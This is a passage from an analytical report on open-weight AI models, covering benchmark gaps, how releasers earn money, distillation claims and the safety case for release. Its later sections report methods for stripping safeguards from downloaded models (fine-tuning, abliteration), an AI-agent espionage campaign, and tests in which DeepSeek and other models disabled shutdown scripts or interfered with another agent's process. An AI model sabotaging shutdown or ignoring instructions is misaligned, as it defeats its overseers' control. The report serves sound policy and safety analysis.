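| Amazon's private long tasks | Ergo, 20.5 | Fable 5.2, 72.6 |

On the first three tests, a customer would hardly notice a gap. GDPval-AA barely separates the models, since Claude Opus 4.8, from an earlier generation, scored higher than Fable 5.2. On long tasks, small differences in reliability add up. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, while one that gets 97% right completes it about 5% of the time. The lag shown by an index that mixes easy and hard tests therefore depends on how it weights them.

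Developers can train for public benchmarks, but Amazon kept its own private tasks out of Ergo's training data. Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro on those tasks deserves some suspicion because the tasks come from Amazon's businesses. The closed models' lead over Ergo is more believable because it makes Amazon's product look worse, although Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service.

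Benchmark scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. Mistral, a French developer, reports that its Mistral Large 4 scores 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Amazon measured 30.1%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare models across several years with a single set of tests. They say R1 matched o1 on many tests but nobody did economically valuable work with it, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic rich.

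Once open models are good enough for a user's work, their distance from the frontier no longer matters to that user. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the research firm RedMonk asked when open models became good enough for everyday professional use, taking the closed models of November 2025 as the standard. RedMonk concluded that open models had reached that level by April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months.

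All these figures assume access to the best open-weight model, usually through a hosting company. On Mozilla's hardware chart, the best model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. A business that leaves Claude to protect its data may therefore fall further behind than one that leaves to save money.

### Why buyers still pay for closed models

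Open models have not taken most of the market, even if they are only months behind and much cheaper. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at roughly six times the price of open ones. Those two figures imply that closed models took 96% of the money (0.8 × 6 ÷ (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1)), the same share that the Linux Foundation reported for May to September 2025. Many customers chose a closed model even when a cheaper open one scored higher. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in such cases could have saved buyers about $25 billion across the whole market in 2025.

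Benchmarks probably overstate this saving, because they leave out much of what companies pay for. Krikorian says closed developers sell a finished product with technical support, help with regulations and somebody to hold liable. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) reports that 79% of developers in Mozilla's survey used open models, but only 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed ones. An analyst at SlashData, which worked on the survey, blamed missing tools and support rather than the models' quality. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it may prefer that explanation, but the figures are consistent with it.

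Customers can also use both open and closed models. The delivery company DoorDash gives routine work to Kimi and keeps Fable for harder tasks. Use of open models has grown quickly this way. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, though their developers don't necessarily collect the revenue.

### How releasers earn money

When several companies host the same model, competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute notes. The developer also pays for training, and it can't recover that cost if it matches the cheapest host's price.

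The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, show how hard this is. According to its prospectus, Z.ai had revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024 and spent about seven times as much, 2.2 billion, on research and development. Around 85% of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, which customers may still pay for when the weights are free. MiniMax had revenue of about $31 million that year, mostly from consumer apps. These figures predate GLM-5 and MiniMax M3 and probably understate current sales, but both companies clearly depended on investors' money at the time.

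Some developers use licences to recover part of what they lose to hosts. Moonshot, Meta and MiniMax set revenue conditions that let them charge successful hosts while small users pay nothing. According to Lambert, K3's licence also requires any product with more than 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Alibaba gave its 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. These conditions protect income but remove some of the freedom that attracts users to open weights.

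A cloud company can earn money from a model without restricting who hosts it. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, said in 2025 that open-weight models are expensive to develop and often lack a clear economic basis. A year later, Amazon published Ergo, which it built in about six months, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. Amazon rents out the model on its own Trainium chips, so customers who choose that option pay Amazon for the computing. If Ergo brings enough customers to the cloud service, Amazon can afford to let others host it.

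Nvidia's motive, selling processors, is more direct. At $25,000 each, about 1,120 processors bring in $28 million, the estimated cost of a large Chinese training run. Nvidia can therefore publish its Nemotron models as marketing. But it also earns money when customers run Kimi or GLM, so it has little reason to spend $700 million on a frontier model. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored only 3.7 on DeepSWE in Amazon's tests. In 2026 Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, which may help it sell processors to people who download any developer's models.

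State money can support models that don't pay for themselves, as Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon shows. RedMonk says China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through measures including a national fund of about $8 billion. This is enough for nearly 300 training runs at $28 million each, but the known contribution to DeepSeek was small compared with what Liang and Tencent put in.

### Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI

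Three start-ups outside China published large models in the autumn of 2026, and each has a different plan for earning money from them.

Mistral offered Large 4, a 1 trillion-parameter model, through its paid service on 6 October and promised to release the weights on 27 October, according to *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026). It published them on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral sells what it calls sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that governments and companies can control, and advertises that it trained Large 4 from scratch in Europe. A customer worried about both American orders and Chinese censorship may pay for installation and support even though the weights are free.

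Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, partly on the basis of its 19.7% score on FrontierCode, which tests whether a software project would accept a model's changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came next with 19.3%. A week later, however, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reported 28.5% for the October version of the DeepSeek model. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

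Thinking Machines earns money from Tinker, a service on which customers fine-tune models. Open weights suit this business because customers can take their customised models elsewhere, so they worry less about depending on the company. Thinking Machines released the first Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, in July. On 5 November it introduced Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. At first the model was available only through Tinker while outside experts tested its safety, and the company planned to publish the weights a week later under the Apache 2.0 licence. Amazon listed the model among open-weight models on 1 December. The delay gave the company time to find dangers before it lost control of the weights, and briefly made Tinker the only service offering the model.

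Reflection's Beam is less capable than its budget might suggest. In the company's own tests, Beam roughly matched GLM-5.2, which was four months older, and trailed K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It scored 26.4 on Amazon's private programming tasks, less than half of K3.1 Pro's score. Reflection emphasises efficiency, claiming that Beam matches GLM-5.2 on reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the computation. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) notes that this figure is estimated from active parameters and answer length, which leaves out prompt processing and other overhead. Reflection is already training a successor, but it will need more investment or large sales to pay for its processor contracts.

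### The distillation dispute

The Chinese start-ups have stayed closest to the frontier with much less computing power, which American officials attribute partly to distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. In September the National Security Agency and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms. The Manhattan Institute repeats both claims to support its plan to protect American labs but offers no technical evidence that outsiders could check.

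Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3. That is too short for Fable to have shaped most of K3's general training, but it may have been long enough to collect examples for the final stages, which need relatively little data. The 3.4 million earlier exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot are about four times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

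Even if the accusation is true, distillation can't explain everything. K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, which it could hardly do by imitation alone. When a program can check the answers, a developer can improve a model through reinforcement learning without a stronger teacher. Chinese developers also publish their methods, so each can build on the others' work.

Distillation still limits how far a follower can get. A developer can't learn from a closed model until it has access to that model, and then it needs time to train its own. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, which gives some idea of how quickly a follower can respond, whatever method it uses. A developer that relies on distillation may therefore stay a few months behind indefinitely, and the closed labs could probably widen the lag by delaying public access to their models. A follower also has much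 less to copy where filters block the answers, as with exploit writing.

Closed developers object that copying makes it harder to pay for frontier research. So far, a lead of a few months seems valuable enough to fund that research. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. Four months at that rate bring in about $22 billion, roughly thirty times the estimated $700 million cost of a training run. This comparison leaves out what Anthropic spends on other research, staff and the computing its customers use, but it suggests that followers would have to take many more customers before frontier runs became unaffordable.

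### The releasers side by side

In this table, the budget is the estimated or reported processor cost of a final training run, unless noted otherwise. The lag is how far a releaser's best recent open-weight model trails the best public closed models. In December 2026, Ergo led the American open-weight models but was about six months behind the best closed ones, so the other American developers were further behind.

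| Releaser | Main motive | Budget | Lag | Likely persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and universities (Ai2, Apertus) | Research and public access | About $3 million to $9 million | Probably over a year | As long as grants and public funds last, usually with small models |
| State-funded institute (Abu Dhabi) | National prestige | About $4 million for the largest K2 Horizon | Unclear, but behind the best Chinese models | As long as the government values the prestige |
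| Chinese start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai) | Reputation, users and investment | About $5 million to $28 million | About 2 to 4 months at release | Strong record, but exposed to investors, chip shortages and export rules |
| Chinese internet companies (Alibaba, Tencent) | Cloud customers | Up to about $28 million | Similar until 2026 | Good for small models, doubtful for flagships |
| Meta | Cheaper AI for its apps, and later a sales argument | $62 million for Llama 3.1 405B | Over 6 months | Likely for older models while it sells newer ones |
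| Amazon | Cloud and chip sales | Undisclosed | About 6 months | Plausible, but based on a single release |
| Nvidia | Processor sales | Undisclosed | Well over 6 months | Strong, because almost any open model helps its sales |
| Western start-ups (Mistral, Thinking Machines, Reflection) | Paid customisation, hosting and support | About $15 million to $45 million | Probably over 6 months | Depends on revenue or new investment |
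| Closed labs (OpenAI, Google, xAI) | Goodwill and developers' loyalty | About $4 million for gpt-oss-120b | About 4 months for gpt-oss in 2025, far longer now | Regular for Google's small models, irregular for the others |
| Modifiers (Dolphin, Hermes) | Fewer refusals | About $18,000 to $290,000 for Hermes 4 | At least that of the original model | Depends on others publishing new weights |

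## The safety case for and against release

A developer that can pay for a near-frontier model still has to decide whether publishing its weights would be safe. The case against publishing a model has five premises:

- The model gives people real help in causing grave harm.
- They could not get as much help elsewhere.
- The model's safeguards do not survive once people can download it.
- Nobody can undo the release.
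- The harm outweighs the benefit.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true of the same model. For instance, if a small model knows too little to help an attacker, its release is permanent but probably harmless.

### Evidence of real help

Most of the evidence comes from tests of ability. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, on offensive hacking and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model about four months older.

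SaferAI's result shows that GLM-5.2 was willing to help, but not that its help would have been enough, because completing test tasks is easier than carrying out an attack. The security firm Irregular gave the model two sets of long hacking problems, and it solved none of them. In one set, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of the break-in but could not finish the rest. Such a model can save a skilled attacker time but can't yet replace one.

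The security firm CrowdStrike reports that an espionage group used a DeepSeek model in attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence companies (Help Net Security, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, 2026). The group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China, began using a program called ARTEX on 17 October 2026 and carried out the attacks over 11 days. ARTEX gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. It ran mostly on the DeepSeek model, while a person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points.

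CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company told another publication the figure was about 140, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The attackers' clearest gain was speed. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar, and some of the success came from material the operator supplied. For the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory, which contained keys the body had probably never replaced.

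This is good evidence that AI helps attackers but weak evidence about open weights. It is unclear whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for DeepSeek's service, which it could have done even if the weights had never been released. The group also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. ARTEX's documentation suggests that the program can also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

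TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the firm's researchers attribute DeepSeek's popularity to its weak guardrails, low running cost and ease of customisation. Of these, only customisation clearly depends on open weights.

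Price matters for attacks on this scale. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Those tokens would cost about $770 at R1's launch price of $0.55 per million, and about $35,000 at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. TeamT5 had recorded no attack with Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run. But it had seen one group use Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems, so keeping a model closed does not stop every attacker from using it.

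A biological attack could do far more harm, but there is less evidence about how much models would help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the only randomised laboratory trial with novices so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 who could use language models completed the series, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

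The people with models did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without, but even that difference could be due to chance. Combining the tasks gives an estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore counts against the idea that mid-2025 models could give novices the skills of a virologist. But only nine people completed the series, so it could not rule out a moderate benefit. Newer models may help more, and people with laboratory training may benefit differently.

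### Marginal risk

Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet because a model adds no danger by repeating what anyone can already look up. A release's marginal risk is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models, tools and information allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument its usual form. Several of its 25 authors worked at organisations that publish open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

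They divided the assessment of a risk into six steps. The table applies the steps to Vapor Panda's campaign.

| Step | Applied to the campaign |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A well-resourced espionage group breaks into ministries and companies |
| Existing risk without open models | The group has attacked governments and other organisations since 2021 |
| Existing defences | Software updates, monitoring and regular replacement of keys |
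| Evidence of marginal risk | Many more targets at once, though a closed model might have allowed the same |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can search their systems for the traces that ARTEX leaves |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | How the group ran DeepSeek, and what the other model contributed |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not covered all the steps. They thought the discussion of cyberattacks in one of the six, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), left out the evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete study may still be right.

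They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers and defenders already had tools for this. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many such models ran on a phone or laptop.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in a July 2024 report that President Biden had ordered. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

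The method still makes sense in 2026, but its low estimate of the risk from hacking is out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. Since then, GLM-5.3 has built complete exploits without human help in Anthropic's tests, and closed models refused much of the work when Hugging Face had to investigate an attack.

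The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3 also depends on what attackers can already use. Most can't get an unfiltered Claude, so the relevant comparison is with a filtered Claude or an older open model, and GLM-5.3 may add a great deal of risk beyond those.

The small increases that Wallace and colleagues warned about can compound quickly. Suppose attackers using existing models have a 1% chance each year of causing a certain disaster, and developers publish any model that raises this chance by no more than a tenth of its current value. If each release raises it by the full tenth, the first takes it to 1.1%, which looks acceptable. After twelve releases it is about 3.1% (1% × 1.1^12), even though every developer has followed the rule.

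Developers could avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed starting point, such as the open models of a particular year. But the developer of the twelfth model could fairly object that withholding it would prevent only the last 0.3 percentage points. A fixed starting point therefore works only if all developers accept it or governments impose it. The example also assumes that defences stay the same. If they improve quickly enough, total risk may not rise.

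### Safeguards after download

There is strong evidence that users can remove current safeguards from a model once they have downloaded it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) collects much of this evidence. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, which has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of open models. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but researchers have restored such knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

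Another method, abliteration, edits a model's weights to suppress a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. It requires no harmful examples for the model to imitate. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Users can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, since fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse.

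The best reply is that closed models' safeguards also fail. Users jailbreak closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues note that people can remove safeguards through the fine-tuning services some closed developers sell. But a closed developer can detect some of this and respond. In 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned their accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have known.

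A closed developer can monitor how its model is used but often can't tell an attacker's request from a defender's. Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This is harder to undo by fine-tuning than refusals are, but it protects less against hacking than against biological threats.

### Whether a release can be undone

A developer can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw an open one, so waiting keeps both choices available. Even ordinary software is hard to withdraw. iTnews reports that the developer of ARTEX took down its code in October because of misuse, but copies, including a commercial edition, kept circulating.

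One objection is that somebody may leak or steal closed weights, as happened with LLaMA. This is a reason for developers to guard their weights better rather than publish them. A stronger objection is that a fixed model becomes less dangerous as the world adapts. Once defenders have used a model to find and repair the flaws it can detect, attackers gain less from it.

That may be true of much hacking, but it is less convincing for biology, where preparing a defence against a new virus can take years. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that people will go on using already released models to make fake sexual images, however good the safeguards in later models are. Old weights can also become more dangerous when somebody writes better software around them. A program such as ARTEX gives an existing model tools and a way to coordinate several agents, and the developer may not have tested the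 model with either before release.

### Models that resist shutdown

People can misuse a model deliberately, but a model may also act against its user's wishes. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 kinds of tests on an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* describes one in which the model solved mathematics problems on a simulated computer and was then warned that starting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The model could accept this or change the script.

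When given only the warning, the model disabled the script in 39% of tests. This fell to about 2.6% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* also reports that the model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests.

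The difference between 39% and 2.6% suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and gave too little weight to an ambiguous warning. Fangcun also said the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. Changing a script on a simulated computer is far from escaping human control, because the owner of a real machine can still switch it off.

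Fangcun's test also does not show that open models are worse in this respect. In 2025 Palisade Research found that two closed models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, tried to sabotage shutdown even after unambiguous instructions, according to The Week's *AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'*. Fangcun tested DeepSeek through the company's public service, so the results concern the model rather than the release of its weights.

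Open release makes such a fault harder to correct. A closed developer can replace the faulty model for every customer, while users of an open-weight model have to install the new version themselves. Tse and colleagues nevertheless leave loss of control out of their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

### What openness offers in return

Even a precise measure of marginal risk would not be enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method does not compare risks with benefits or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed.

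One benefit of release is that outside researchers can examine the model's internal activity, remove its safeguards to see what it can do, and repeat a test years later on the same version. When a closed developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer check earlier findings about it. But some scrutiny does not require the weights. Fangcun found DeepSeek's faults through the paid service, and government institutes test closed models with the developers' help. The weights also reveal little about the training data, which researchers need to find out where a bias came from.

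Much safety research depends on access to a model's weights. Researchers building a safeguard that survives fine-tuning have to fine-tune a model, and much research into how models work requires access to their internals. Filters on closed models can also block legitimate studies. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who simulated people's online behavior, including abusive language that most closed models would have suppressed.

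Older and smaller open models are enough for much of this research. But Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so tests on small models may understate the problem in large ones. This is a good reason to give researchers access to large models, but a weaker one for giving everyone access.

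Open weights also protect users from losing a supplier, as happened with the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026. The Cato Institute argues that open models can keep a government from interfering with people's access to information and services. This protection doesn't depend on trusting any particular company or administration.

The safety case for release is weaker if everyone relies on the same open model. Kapoor and colleagues compare such dependence to the reliance on a few chip designs that let the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws create security risks across many computers. They expect open models to reduce this danger because users can adapt them in different ways. Tse and colleagues emphasise the opposite effect: if a few open models underlie many products, a fault in one model spreads to every product built on it. Both effects are plausible, because fine-tuning changes how a model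 answers but can leave a deeper weakness in place.

### Whether open weights disperse power

The broadest argument for release is that a few companies should not control a technology that much of society may come to depend on. But few organisations can train a frontier model, and not many more can run one, so whether release would spread power depends on which kind of power is meant.

| Power | With closed weights | With open weights |
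|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the model will answer | The developer | Anyone able to modify it |
| Setting the price of access | The developer and its licensed hosts | Competing hosts, subject to the licence |
| Cutting off a user | The developer, a host or a government | A host or a government, but only for users who rent |
| Building the next model | A few large companies | Still few, though more can learn from the published one |
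| Supplying the processors | Nvidia and a few others | The same companies |

Open weights do the most to disperse the power to decide how a model behaves. A closed developer sets one policy for hundreds of millions of people, while users of an open-weight model can adopt different ones. But the modified versions that serve these users also give unskilled attackers a model without safeguards, so it is hard to get this benefit without the risk.

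Control over access spreads less widely. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 depend on a hosting company, though having several hosts to choose from is better than having one supplier. The developer keeps some influence where larger hosts need its agreement, as they do for K3.

Publishing weights does little to spread the power to build new models or supply chips. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among providers of computing and specialised hardware.

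Release can also strengthen those already in power. A repressive government without its own AI industry can run a published model for surveillance, and no supplier can cut it off. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more worried about models that governments build in secret, but most governments can't build their own, so open weights matter more in their case.

Whether these benefits outweigh the risk depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that publishing a model is worth $5 billion to its users and that a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If release raises the chance of a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is $10 billion, twice the benefit. If it raises the chance by only 0.01 points, the expected loss is $1 billion and release is worthwhile. A trial like Hong and colleagues' is far too small to distinguish these cases.

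### Between full release and none

Some developers and researchers therefore try to keep part of the benefit while reducing the risk. One way is staged release, as when OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2. Developers can also stage access to a single model, first for a few vetted testers, then for customers of a service, and finally for anyone who wants the weights.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and Z.ai then published the weights.

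Two weeks gave the partners time to find some problems, but many organisations need longer to repair their software. A staged release protects people only if the developer is prepared to stop between stages, and Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, which put pressure on it to publish on time regardless of the test results.

A developer can also stop permanently before the last stage. Under structured access, approved researchers study a model in a controlled setting, with deeper access than ordinary customers have. This preserves much of the scrutiny and safety research, but it leaves power with the developer and doesn't protect users from losing their supplier. Letting approved users download the weights would help those users more, but a single leak could make the weights public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

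A longer delay could give defenders time to use equally capable closed models first. Open models already lag behind closed ones in hacking, so defenders get some warning even without a deliberate delay. If a developer finished a model four months behind the frontier and waited another six, it would release a model ten months behind. That might be acceptable to a hospital that needs stable software, but not to a company that wants to replace the newest Claude. The developer would also lose customers to any rival that didn't wait. A delay of months would achieve little against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for.

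Thresholds for each area of risk, such as DeepSeek's, are more selective because they hold back only models with dangerous skills. Tse and colleagues propose that developers publish models in a green zone, restrict or stage the release of those in a yellow zone, and suspend the release of those in a red zone. The thresholds would be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer has to consider what the most capable downloader could turn an open-weight model into.

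Their thresholds also depend on how well society can withstand an attack. If companies that make DNA to order check every request for dangerous sequences, for example, a model skilled in biology is less of a threat. But published weights reach every country at once, including those where nobody checks orders, so a developer would have to plan for the weakest defences. The framework also relies on overall judgement rather than fixed numbers, so a company that wants to publish has considerable freedom to place its model in the green zone.

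Better technical methods would make these decisions easier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2025) describes 16 unsolved problems, covering training data, training methods, testing, release and monitoring after release. One is to build safeguards that survive deliberate modification of the model, and another is to test how durable those safeguards are. Progress on building them depends on better tests because, as Tse and colleagues warn, current tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

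A central premise of the case against release is that downloaders can remove a model's safeguards. Existing safeguards typically fail when somebody fine-tunes the model, edits its weights or merges it with another, so a developer has to assume that some downloaders will use everything the model has learned. The premise would no longer hold for a model whose safeguards survived determined retraining.
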